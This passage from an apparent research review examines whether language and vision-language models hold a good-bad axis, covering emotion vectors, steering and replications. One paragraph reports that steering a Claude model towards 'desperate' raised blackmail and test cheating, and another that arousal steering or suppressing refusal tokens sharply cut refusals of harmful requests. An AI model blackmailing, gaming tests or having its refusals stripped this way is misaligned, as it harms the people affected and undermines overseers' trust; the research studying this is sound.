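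Steering along it also changed the models' reasoning. Lu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about claims such as "'ice' comes before 'house' in alphabetical order". When steered towards "right", models sometimes wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was correct. Each unit of steering against the truth multiplied the odds of such a false but consistent argument, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11, and by about 19 on factual questions. Sometimes the reasoning stayed correct and only the answer changed. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that "house" comes before "ice" but still answered "right".

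The main results held in all eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The best layers were 42% to 74% of the way through the network, and steering shifted judgements of value statements and headlines in every model. All eight models date from 2024, so newer ones may differ.

### Similar scores from different directions

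The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare the scores that two axes give to the same items. They don't compare the axes themselves. Lu and colleagues report that second comparison in their supplement, and the numbers are much lower:

| Axis compared with the one from value statements | Scores, 14B model | Directions, 14B model | Scores, all eight models | Directions, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
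| Word valence | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.861 to 0.993 | 0.327 to 0.684 |
| Alphabet truth | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.741 to 0.999 | 0.382 to 0.804 |

Both sets of numbers can be right, because near-perfect correlations are easy to get when the points fall into two clusters. Suppose the activations before "right" and before "wrong" form two clusters of equal size, with the same scatter in every direction. Let $u$ be the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's, and let $c$ be the cosine between $u$ and some other direction $w$. If each centre lies $d$ standard deviations from the midpoint, the scores along $u$ and $w$ have a correlation of

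$$r = \frac{c\,\sqrt{d^{2}+1}}{\sqrt{c^{2}d^{2}+1}}$$

With $d = 10$, a cosine of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.985, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.953. As the clusters move further apart, the correlation approaches 1 for any positive cosine. A correlation of 0.995 therefore shows that both axes separate the same two groups of answers, but the axes could still point in quite different directions.

The lower figures are still far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the axes share a component. But these figures are poor evidence for a single axis, because a correlation of 0.556 between two directions means that only about 31% (0.556²) of the squared length of one lies along the other.

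### Is it "good" or "yes"?

It is also unclear what the shared component represents. The axis comes from activations just before the model answers whether it supports a statement. At that point, a model that approves of legal abortion is also about to agree with the sentence "Abortion should be a legal option", so PCA cannot separate the approval from the agreement.

The alphabet task suggests that the axis represents agreement rather than goodness. Steering towards "support" makes models accept the claim that "ice" comes before "house", although there is nothing good about that order. The axis may not represent truth either. In seven of the eight models, scores from the single-letter alphabet task predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. Gemma 2 9B was right only 51% of the time. Its scores perfectly separated the claims it called "right" from those it called "wrong"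 (an AUC of 1, where 0.5 is chance), but separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of only 0.706. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, whose scores tracked the truth better than its answers did.

The headline task is evidence against an explanation based on agreement, since a headline's sentiment isn't a claim that the model can agree with. But a preference for the first option could explain part of the effect, because the favourable answer came first in every fixed two-option prompt in the supplement (A before B, M before N, "Positive" before "Negative", "right" before "wrong"). It can't explain all of it, because the axis also steered ratings on a scale that began with complete opposition.

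A question to which "yes" means something bad would help to decide. Take the photograph of the man under the crate and steer the model towards the positive end of the axis. The three explanations predict different answers:

| Question and order of the options | Axis means "good" | Axis means "yes" | Axis means "first option" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this scene safe? Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is this scene safe? No or yes | Yes | Yes | No |
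| Is this scene harmful? Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is this scene harmful? No or yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the first row resembles the prompts that Lu and colleagues used. Their supplement contains no prompt that asks whether something is bad, harmful or wrong and has "yes" as the correct answer, so they lack the control that would separate "good" from "yes".

Two of Lu and colleagues' tasks come close to separating "good" from "yes". In one, steering changed yes-or-no answers across a set of 30 factual questions, including a few where "yes" affirms something unpleasant, such as whether sharks can get cancer. That fits "yes" better than "good", but they report only one overall effect, so the unpleasant questions may have behaved differently. The word-pair task fits "good" better, because choosing "kind" over "cruel" doesn't involve agreeing with anyone, and they varied the order of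 the words. But about a third of the 80 pairs set a word against its own negation, as in "moral" and "immoral", and one pair is "support" and "oppose". An axis for affirming and denying would also do well on those pairs. Results for "joyful" and "angry" alone would be more informative than the single slope for all 80 pairs.

### Measuring the pull of "yes"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, built a control of this kind for models' written answers. Huang asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 20 moral dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials, and varied independently whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" and which option came first. The same arithmetic works for pictures. Let $p_S$ be the probability that a model answers "yes" to "Is this scene safe?" and $p_H$ the probability that it answers "yes" to "Is this scene harmful?" Then

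$$z = p_S - p_H, \qquad b = p_S + p_H - 1$$

where $z$ measures the model's view of the scene and $b$ its pull towards "yes". Suppose that $p_S$ starts at 0.3 and $p_H$ at 0.7, so that $z$ is −0.4 and $b$ is 0. If steering changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, $z$ rises to 0.6 and $b$ stays at 0, as an axis for "good" would predict. If it changes them to 0.8 and 0.9 instead, $z$ rises only to −0.1 while $b$ jumps to 0.7, and the axis mostly means "yes". Someone who asked only about safety would see the same rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in both cases.

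Huang's results also show that a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" has several parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without extended reasoning, had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from the word ("no" over "yes") and −0.21 from the position of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on the standard test (−0.08), but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of older models, found a bias towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Because a bias towards a word can oppose a bias towards a verdict, a good control for steering should also vary the labels.

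These studies examined models' answers rather than their activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied the activations behind two kinds of flattering behaviour, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for agreement and praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 at every layer, and steering along one left the other behaviour almost unchanged. So a model can have largely separate directions for agreement and praise. But praising a user is different from judging a scene good, so this result shows only that such a separation is possible.

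A more direct approach is to find a valence axis without asking the model anything. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used one short story for each of nine emotions, plus 50 paraphrases of each story. It averaged the activations for each emotion and took the main axis of variation among the nine averages. This axis correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence in seven of 14 language models, but it failed in three older, small models. Because the models weren't asked a question, the result can't be explained by a "yes" answer. However, nine averages are few, and the study found that other directions also carry sentiment. Research on emotion vectors, which are directions for individual emotions, uses many more stories.

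### Different kinds of good

An axis that doesn't encode "yes" might still mix several meanings of "good". *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this by varying morality and grammar independently. The study used 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Across the 68 sentences, the correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for humans, 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

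The activations showed a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues built one direction from good and bad deeds and another from correct and incorrect sentences. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' scores on the two directions correlated at 0.75. Reversing the morality component in the activations reduced the confusion in the models' ratings, so that component was at least partly causing the confusion.

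Immoral content lowered the grammar scores, but bad grammar had little effect on the moral scores. A single axis for everything good would have produced errors in both directions, so the results fit better with separate signals, where the moral signal affects the others. The size of that effect varied. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested mostly separated grammar from morality, though in some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, morality affected estimates of how much an object cost.

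### Bad news early, good news late

A two-ended axis also requires bad to be the opposite of good, with neutral in the middle. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that language models process good and bad separately. The experiments used three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B) and 100 situations, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one situation, the writer is accepted into a dream PhD programme, is rejected from it, or receives an email about it.

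Venkatesh used activation patching, which shows where changing a model's activations changes its output. He ran the neutral version and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with some from the good or bad version. He then measured the average log probability of words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Patches from good news had the most effect 53% to 66% of the way through the network, and patches from bad news at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" are easy to recognise early, whereas a warm response requires more context.

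There are two reasons to doubt the early peak. First, most of the words on the "negative" list are flat rather than negative, so the measure partly compares congratulation with indifference. Venkatesh got the same overall direction of response using lists with plainly negative words, but checked only the final outputs, not the layers. Second, the peak is ambiguously defined as the layer with the maximum change in the score. Bad news should *lower* the score, so unless the maximum ignores the sign, it would pick out a layer where patching in bad news lowered the score least.

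The steering results add to this doubt. Adding the good-news direction made 92% to 100% of neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it made 70% to 84% of them more negative, which is roughly what we would expect from a two-ended axis. The bad-news direction, taken from the early layers, had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama.

A different measure gives roughly the opposite order. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, built directions for individual emotions in six Gemma 2 models and checked at which layer each direction pointed towards its own word in the output vocabulary. In the four smaller models, positive words ranked higher at the first layer, and this held after controls for word frequency. In the two largest, positive words became readable one or two layers before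 negative ones. By the last layer, negative words ranked higher in all six. This doesn't refute Venkatesh, because a direction can be readable as a word without affecting the answer, but it makes "negative before positive" hard to accept as a general rule.

Nor would different depths prove that there are two axes. A model could write to the same direction at an early layer for "rejected" and at a later one for "accepted". A better test compares good and bad with neutral at the same layer:

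$$\cos\big(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

The value would be near −1 if good and bad were two ends of a single axis, and near 0 if they were unrelated signals. Anything that good and bad news share, such as being more exciting than neutral news, would raise the value. Venkatesh took the two directions from different layers, so they don't provide this comparison.

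The usual difference-of-means vector, $\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}}$, can't provide it either, because the neutral average cancels out. This matters most for mixed scenes. On a single axis, the man's smile and the crate above his head might cancel, so the photograph would score the same as an empty car park. If a model has separate signals for good and bad, both could be high for the building site and low for the car park. A researcher who measured only the difference between the signals would miss this.

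## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in open language models

Researchers can look for a good-bad axis without assuming one by building a separate direction for each of many emotions and checking whether the axis appears in how those directions are arranged. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this for the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Other groups have built similar directions in open models, which helps show which results are particular to Claude.

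### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". It wrote 12 stories per word on each of 100 topics, such as a rejected scholarship application or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey nervousness, for example, through details like pacing and sweaty palms. The topics were the same for every emotion, so a vector can't simply reflect what the stories are about, as it could if most of the sad ones were about funerals.

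They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each raw emotion vector is the average for that emotion minus the average over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes anything the emotions share, such as being emotional at all.

To remove other irrelevant variation, the researchers ran PCA on activations from emotionless dialogues and projected the top components, which together explained half the variance, out of each emotion vector. This made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the main findings also held without this step. Most measurements come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

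The stories describe how a character feels, so the vectors are built as directions for depicted emotion. Further tests are needed to show whether they also respond to danger or anything else that makes a situation bad.

### Valence and arousal among 171 emotions

When Sofroniew and colleagues ran PCA on the 171 vectors, the first component explained 26% of the variance and ordered the emotions from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. An older study had collected human ratings for 45 of the emotions. Across those 45, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

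PCA did not use the ratings, so this is better evidence of a valence axis than a trained probe would be. Valence is the largest single difference between emotions, but about three-quarters of the variation among the vectors lies in other directions. The model also distinguishes many kinds of bad feeling.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising. They thought a simple embeddings model might show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested something close to this on Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that is the same in every context. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the stories for each emotion and built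 emotion vectors from the averages.

The first component of these vectors correlated with human valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. So a good part of the valence geometry comes from the vocabulary of happy and unhappy stories, even when the stories never name the emotion. The correlation for arousal rose from 0.18 for the embeddings to 0.67 at the later layer, so the network has to compute most of it.

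### The situation or the words

To test whether the vectors respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that differ by as little as one digit. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol), says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In early layers, the vectors' activity showed no clear systematic difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, especially at the last token before the model's reply.

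This prompt resembles the photograph of the man under the crate, because the user is cheerful but in danger. A direction that tracked only depicted emotion would not distinguish the two doses, since the user sounds equally happy in both. Some of the signal just before the reply may reflect the worried answer the model is about to give. But the vector's activation also rose within the user's message, which fits better with the model assessing the situation.

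The effect also appears in a small open model. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct six prompts that each contained a number, such as a Tylenol dose, and varied that number. Hong tracked four emotions in each prompt, and 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction.

Negation gave a similar pattern across layers. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. At the emotion word itself, the vector for that emotion was active in early layers in both cases, but by the late layers it was near zero for the negated version. A score taken from an early layer would therefore be similar for "happy" and "not happy".

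Another set of tests used eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in a good reply. In one, the user had put an entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activations at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activations just before the reply. The activations just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. The same vectors thus represent the user's emotion while the model reads and the reply's emotion when the model is about to write.

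Sofroniew and colleagues also built vectors from dialogues for which they chose the human's and the AI's emotions independently. For a given emotion, the vector for the current speaker and the vector for the other speaker were nearly at right angles. It made little difference which speaker was the AI, or whether the speakers were labeled "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead. The original story vectors were closer to the current-speaker vectors. A photograph has no speaker, so it is unclear which set it should activate. The next section compares vectors from stories with vectors from pictures.

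### No lasting mood

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase and the words about to follow. They change when the text moves on, unlike the sadness of someone who has just received terrible news, which persists while they read a cheerful sentence. When a text described a person as calm and later mentioned her again, the "calm" vector's activation at the later mention was low in early layers and rose in later ones. The model seems to use attention to retrieve the emotion when it is relevant, instead of carrying it along at every token.

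Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting signal. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions and either expressed it, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and they trained a classifier to recognise the emotion in all these cases. On held-out dialogues of the same kinds, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with about 7% by chance. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. They could not rule out that the model stores a lasting mood nonlinearly, or in information that attention can retrieve later.

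This also affects how to score a scene. In a description of the building site, a vector such as "happy" might be active at "smiles" and inactive a few words later at "torn strap". A monitor that read only one of these positions could easily score the whole scene wrongly.

### The same geometry in open models

Hollowell's study is the closest replication of the geometry, using the same emotion words, prompts and procedure as the original. It used a base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the valence axis must come from the initial training on text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) examined two smaller, assistant-trained models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers tested both models on both sets.

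| Study | Model | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. The first two rows come from one layer chosen in advance and use the same 45 emotions, while the last two report each model's best layer, out of 31 and 40 respectively, and use a different set of human ratings. Because Hollowell's valence figure is based on only 45 emotions, its 95% interval is wide (0.54 to 0.85) and includes the result for Claude. Still, every model has a strong valence component in at least one layer.

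The arousal result is less reliable. In Gemma 2 27B, the correlation between arousal and the second component changed sign several times before settling in the later layers, and the match disappeared when Hollowell ran PCA on only the 45 rated emotions, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated despite the nearly identical figure. In the two smaller models, the correlation reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by Gemma, but never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus. This may be because Gemma's stories varied more in intensity.

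The layers where the first component tracks valence also differ between models. In Apertus, its correlation with valence was near zero in the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaked early and, for the stories Apertus wrote, fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed around that layer, so the model probably still represented valence, but valence was no longer the largest difference between emotions. Anyone who uses the first component as the good-bad direction therefore needs to check that it tracks valence at each layer of each new model.

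Hollowell also looked at where the vectors respond most strongly in ordinary text. In documents that contained the emotion's own word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time, so the vectors don't simply detect that word. But at least 52% of the vectors had their highest peaks on tokens that don't express a concept. It is therefore risky to infer what a vector represents from a few striking examples of text that activates it.

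### A circle or a V

Two studies used text written by people instead of stories written by models. Both drew on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled for 27 emotions and neutral. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports its size as 211,225 text samples. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports 58,009 comments, each with three or five raters. The larger number probably counts each comment once per rater.

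Sun and colleagues computed a vector for each of 27 emotions by subtracting the average activation on neutral comments from the average on comments with that emotion. They asked the model to rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, then used ridge regression to find combinations of principal components that predicted the ratings. This gave perpendicular valence and arousal axes, on which the emotions lay roughly in a circle, as in Russell's model of human emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, at the layer with the best fit, the standard deviation of their distances from the centre was about a quarter of the average distance. It was about a third in two Qwen3 models.

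Positions on the valence axis correlated with the ratings at 0.96 or 0.97 in all three models, and positions on the arousal axis at 0.79 to 0.87. These correlations are for the same 27 emotions that the regression used, so they are weak evidence of how well the axes work on new material. In a better test, which used human ratings of 44,728 English words, the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which a single word doesn't provide.

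Choi and Weber instead found that emotions formed a V on a two-dimensional map, with neutral at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. To make the map, they trained a classifier to tell apart each pair of emotions from a model's activations, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. The map matched human ratings significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B, and 34 of 80 layers of Llama 3 70B. They used only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, 14% to 21% of the total, so the map describes the clearest cases.

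The V appears because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be more intense than neutral ones. This complicates the previous section's test for whether good and bad are opposite ends of one axis. Suppose neutral lies at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and anger at (−1, 1), where the first number is valence and the second is arousal. Valence alone separates the three, but the directions from neutral to joy and from neutral to anger have a cosine of 0, which would suggest two unrelated signals. The test therefore needs to remove arousal first, or use good and bad examples that are no more intense than the neutral ones.

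The two shapes conflict less than they seem to, because neutral forms the point of the V, and Sun and colleagues plotted only the 27 emotions, without neutral. Both shapes also allow a straight valence axis. Choi and Weber did find some curvature. In Gemma 2 9B, distances along the curved arrangement were typically 1 to 1.8 times the straight-line distances, but they concluded that straight-line methods are still a good approximation.

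### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect a model's choices. They described 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the activities in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the 4,032 answers to give each activity an Elo score, a type of rating also used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

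Next, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of emotion vectors at the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then added emotion vectors at the descriptions of only half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

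All the vectors had the same strength, so a general disturbance of the model would not explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering. The model answered only "A" or "B", so the vectors can't have worked just by making pleasant or unpleasant words more likely. The experiment comes close to the causal test in the first section, which requires a change in a decision that doesn't use the words "good" or "bad". However, adding the "hostile" vector to a description may change what the model takes the activity to be, rather than how it evaluates the same activity.

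Steering an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" raised its blackmail rate from 22% to 72% in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone. On impossible coding tasks, steering with the same vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at the most negative strength to about 70% at the most positive. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't explain these effects.

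Sofroniew and colleagues take their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts that influence its behaviour, not that it feels emotions. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) questions whether the vectors' "valence" functions as valence at all. The later section on models' own likes and dislikes discusses this issue.

Hong repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replicated the correlations but not the steering effects. The "content" vector correlated with preferences at 0.70 and "hostile" at −0.71, almost the same as in Claude. But steering with "content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved the scores in the expected direction, and the correlation that had been 0.85 in Claude was −0.962 in Llama.

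Hong's explanation is that positive vectors raised the scores of helpful activities but lowered those of unsafe and unpleasant ones by more. Hong attributes the small shifts to Llama's weaker preferences, which put its scores closer together. But Claude's range of scores (about 500 to 3,000) was about twice as wide as Llama's (about 400 to 1,600), while the "blissful" vector shifted Claude's scores 46 times as much as the "content" vector shifted Llama's.

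The choice of layers may matter more. Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers they had identified as relevant, whereas Hong steered only layer 21 of 32. By layer 21, attention may already have copied information from the descriptions to the answer position, as seems to happen with information from picture positions in LLaVA-NeXT. A shift of 4.6 points changes an even choice by less than one percentage point, so the reversed sign is weak evidence that positive emotion vectors work backwards in Llama.

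Steering open models changes the tone of their writing. Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 130 neutral prompts and scored the valence of the resulting text from 1 to 5. Steering along the valence axis moved the score by up to 0.75 in one direction and 0.73 in the other. Steering along the arousal axis also changed how often the model refused harmful requests. On one benchmark, a moderate increase in arousal reduced refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%, while steering along random directions had almost no effect.

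The model may not have evaluated the requests differently, however. Sun and colleagues found that words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie on the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the space, so steering away from that side makes them less likely. To see how much refusals depend on particular words, they stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying as it wrote. Even without steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect. An emotion direction can therefore change a decision by making certain words more or less likely, which is a reason to prefer tests with neutral labels such as "A" and "B".

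Choi and Weber's steering test shows another way a large effect can mislead. They steered Llama 3 70B towards joy or anger while it wrote single sentences, and three people rated the results from 1 to 10. The joyful sentences averaged 7.29 for valence and the angry ones 1.08. But the angry sentences were also much less coherent, averaging 2.43 for coherence against 8.45, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. Steering clearly affects the output, but incoherent sentences full of expletives are poor evidence that the model would judge a situation to be worse.

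## Emotion vectors from stories and from pictures compared

The emotion vectors in the last section all came from text, so they don't show whether a sad picture activates the same direction as a sad story. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, built emotion vectors from stories and from pictures inside the same VLMs. The two kinds of vector point in quite different directions, but adding either one to the activations has nearly the same effect on how the model interprets a facial expression.

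### Seven sources and six emotions

Xing and colleagues collected examples of the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), along with neutral examples, from each of seven sources. Three were sets of stories written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL. Two were collections of photographs of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB. The image generator Qwen-Image produced the last two, a set of portraits and a set of scenes. The prompts for the scenes named a setting and an "atmosphere", such as fear, instead of asking for an expressive face.

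The main experiments used Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, three open VLMs with about 8 billion parameters each. InternVL3.5's language model is based on Qwen3, so Ministral-3 is the more independent check. The researchers left two sizes of Gemma 3 out of the main analysis and later used them to test whether the results carried over.

For a picture, they averaged the residual stream over all the visual tokens, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. For a story, they averaged from the 50th token onwards, as in the study of Claude. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all examples of emotion $e$, written as a row vector, the emotion vector is

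$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'}\mu_{e'}, \qquad v_e = \frac{d_e\,(I - UU^{\top})}{\lVert d_e\,(I - UU^{\top}) \rVert}$$

The columns of $U$ are the main directions of variation among neutral examples, which the study of Claude also removed. The division scales the result to length 1. Three models and seven sources gave 21 sets of six vectors.

Four of the six emotions are unpleasant, so the average that the formula subtracts is also unpleasant. If happiness has a valence of 1, surprise 0, and the other four −1, the average is −0.5. Subtracting it leaves happiness at 1.5 but sadness at only −0.5. A "sadness" vector built this way may contain little general unpleasantness and mostly reflect how sadness differs from fear, anger and disgust.

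### Valence, arousal and the choice of examples

After subtraction of their average, six vectors can vary in at most five dimensions, so an even spread would give each principal component 20% of the variance. The first component explained 30% to 46%. Across the 21 sets, the median correlation between this component and human valence ratings of the six emotions was 0.90, with a range from 0.47 to 0.98. The second component matched arousal less well, with a median of 0.58. The table shows the average absolute correlation over the three models for each source:

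| Source | Examples per emotion | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,200 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 1,200 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 1,200 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AffectNet faces | 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| RAF-DB faces | 281 to 500 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic portraits | 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic scenes | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

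Valence is more consistent than arousal, but neither follows a simple division between text and pictures. The choice of examples affects the vectors more than the choice of model does. Xing and colleagues compared sets of vectors using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets have the same arrangement, even if one is rotated. It ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across models with the same source of examples, and from 0.69 to 0.98 across sources with the same model.

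In all three models, the RAF-DB vectors placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas vectors from the other sources more often paired disgust with anger and fear with surprise. Of the 50 RAF-DB test photographs most similar to the RAF-DB disgust vector in Qwen3-VL, only 8% showed disgust, while 46% showed happiness and 44% were neutral. The vector was still informative when compared with the other five, since the six vectors together identified 60% of the disgusted faces correctly.

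Selecting different examples from the same source can also change the result. In InternVL3.5, the AffectNet vectors had a valence correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the researchers kept only the photographs that Qwen3-VL had labelled correctly, while random subsets of the same size averaged 0.56. The same filter lowered Qwen3-VL's valence correlation on its own stories from 0.90 to 0.75.

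Each of these correlations is based on six points. Two unrelated sets of six numbers typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.38, and conventional statistical significance requires about 0.81. Only one of the six emotions, happiness, is clearly pleasant. With the made-up valence scores above, a component that scored happiness high and the other five emotions equally low would correlate with valence at 0.88. A high correlation could therefore mean that the component tracks good and bad, or only that it detects smiles. The study of Claude provides much better evidence on this point because it used 171 emotions, but it covers only text.

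### Different directions, similar effects

Xing and colleagues compared story vectors with picture vectors for the same emotion in the same model. Across 36 combinations of model, story set and picture set, the average cosine similarity was only 0.15 to 0.31.

These values are 10 to 20 times the 0.016 that is typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but activations are not random vectors. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, 2026) measured the cosine between arbitrary activations in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. They found about 0.75 for two activations of the same kind and 0.65 for one from text and one from an image, because all activations share a large common component. Subtracting an average, as Xing and colleagues did, should remove most of this component, but other structure unrelated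 to emotion could remain, so exceeding 0.016 is weak evidence that the vectors share emotional content. A cosine of 0.25 also means that only about 6% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other.

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers showed the models photographs of faces, asked "How does this person feel?" and had the answer begin with "They feel". At one layer, they added an emotion vector, scaled to half the average length of the activations there, to the residual stream at every visual token. In Qwen3-VL, vectors built from AffectNet raised the log probability of the added emotion by 4.96 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 140. They lowered the log probability of the other five emotions by 1.43. Random directions of the same length changed both by about 0.2, and subtracting the emotion vectors reversed the effects.

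The researchers then replaced the picture vectors with vectors from Qwen3-VL's stories, without adjusting them for pictures:

| Model | Cosine between story and picture vectors | Picture vectors: added emotion / others | Story vectors: added emotion / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.25 | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.24 | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.20 | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 |

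The table shows results for AffectNet photographs. On RAF-DB photographs, the story vectors affected the added emotion slightly more than the picture vectors did in all three models.

The story vectors' effect can't come only from their small overlap with the picture vectors. At a cosine of 0.25, a push of 0.5 along a story vector moves the activations just 0.125 along the picture vector. A push of 0.1 along the picture vectors raised the log probability by 1.66, far less than the 4.77 from the story vectors.

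A better explanation is that both vectors contain the same effective part, along with different parts that do little. Write

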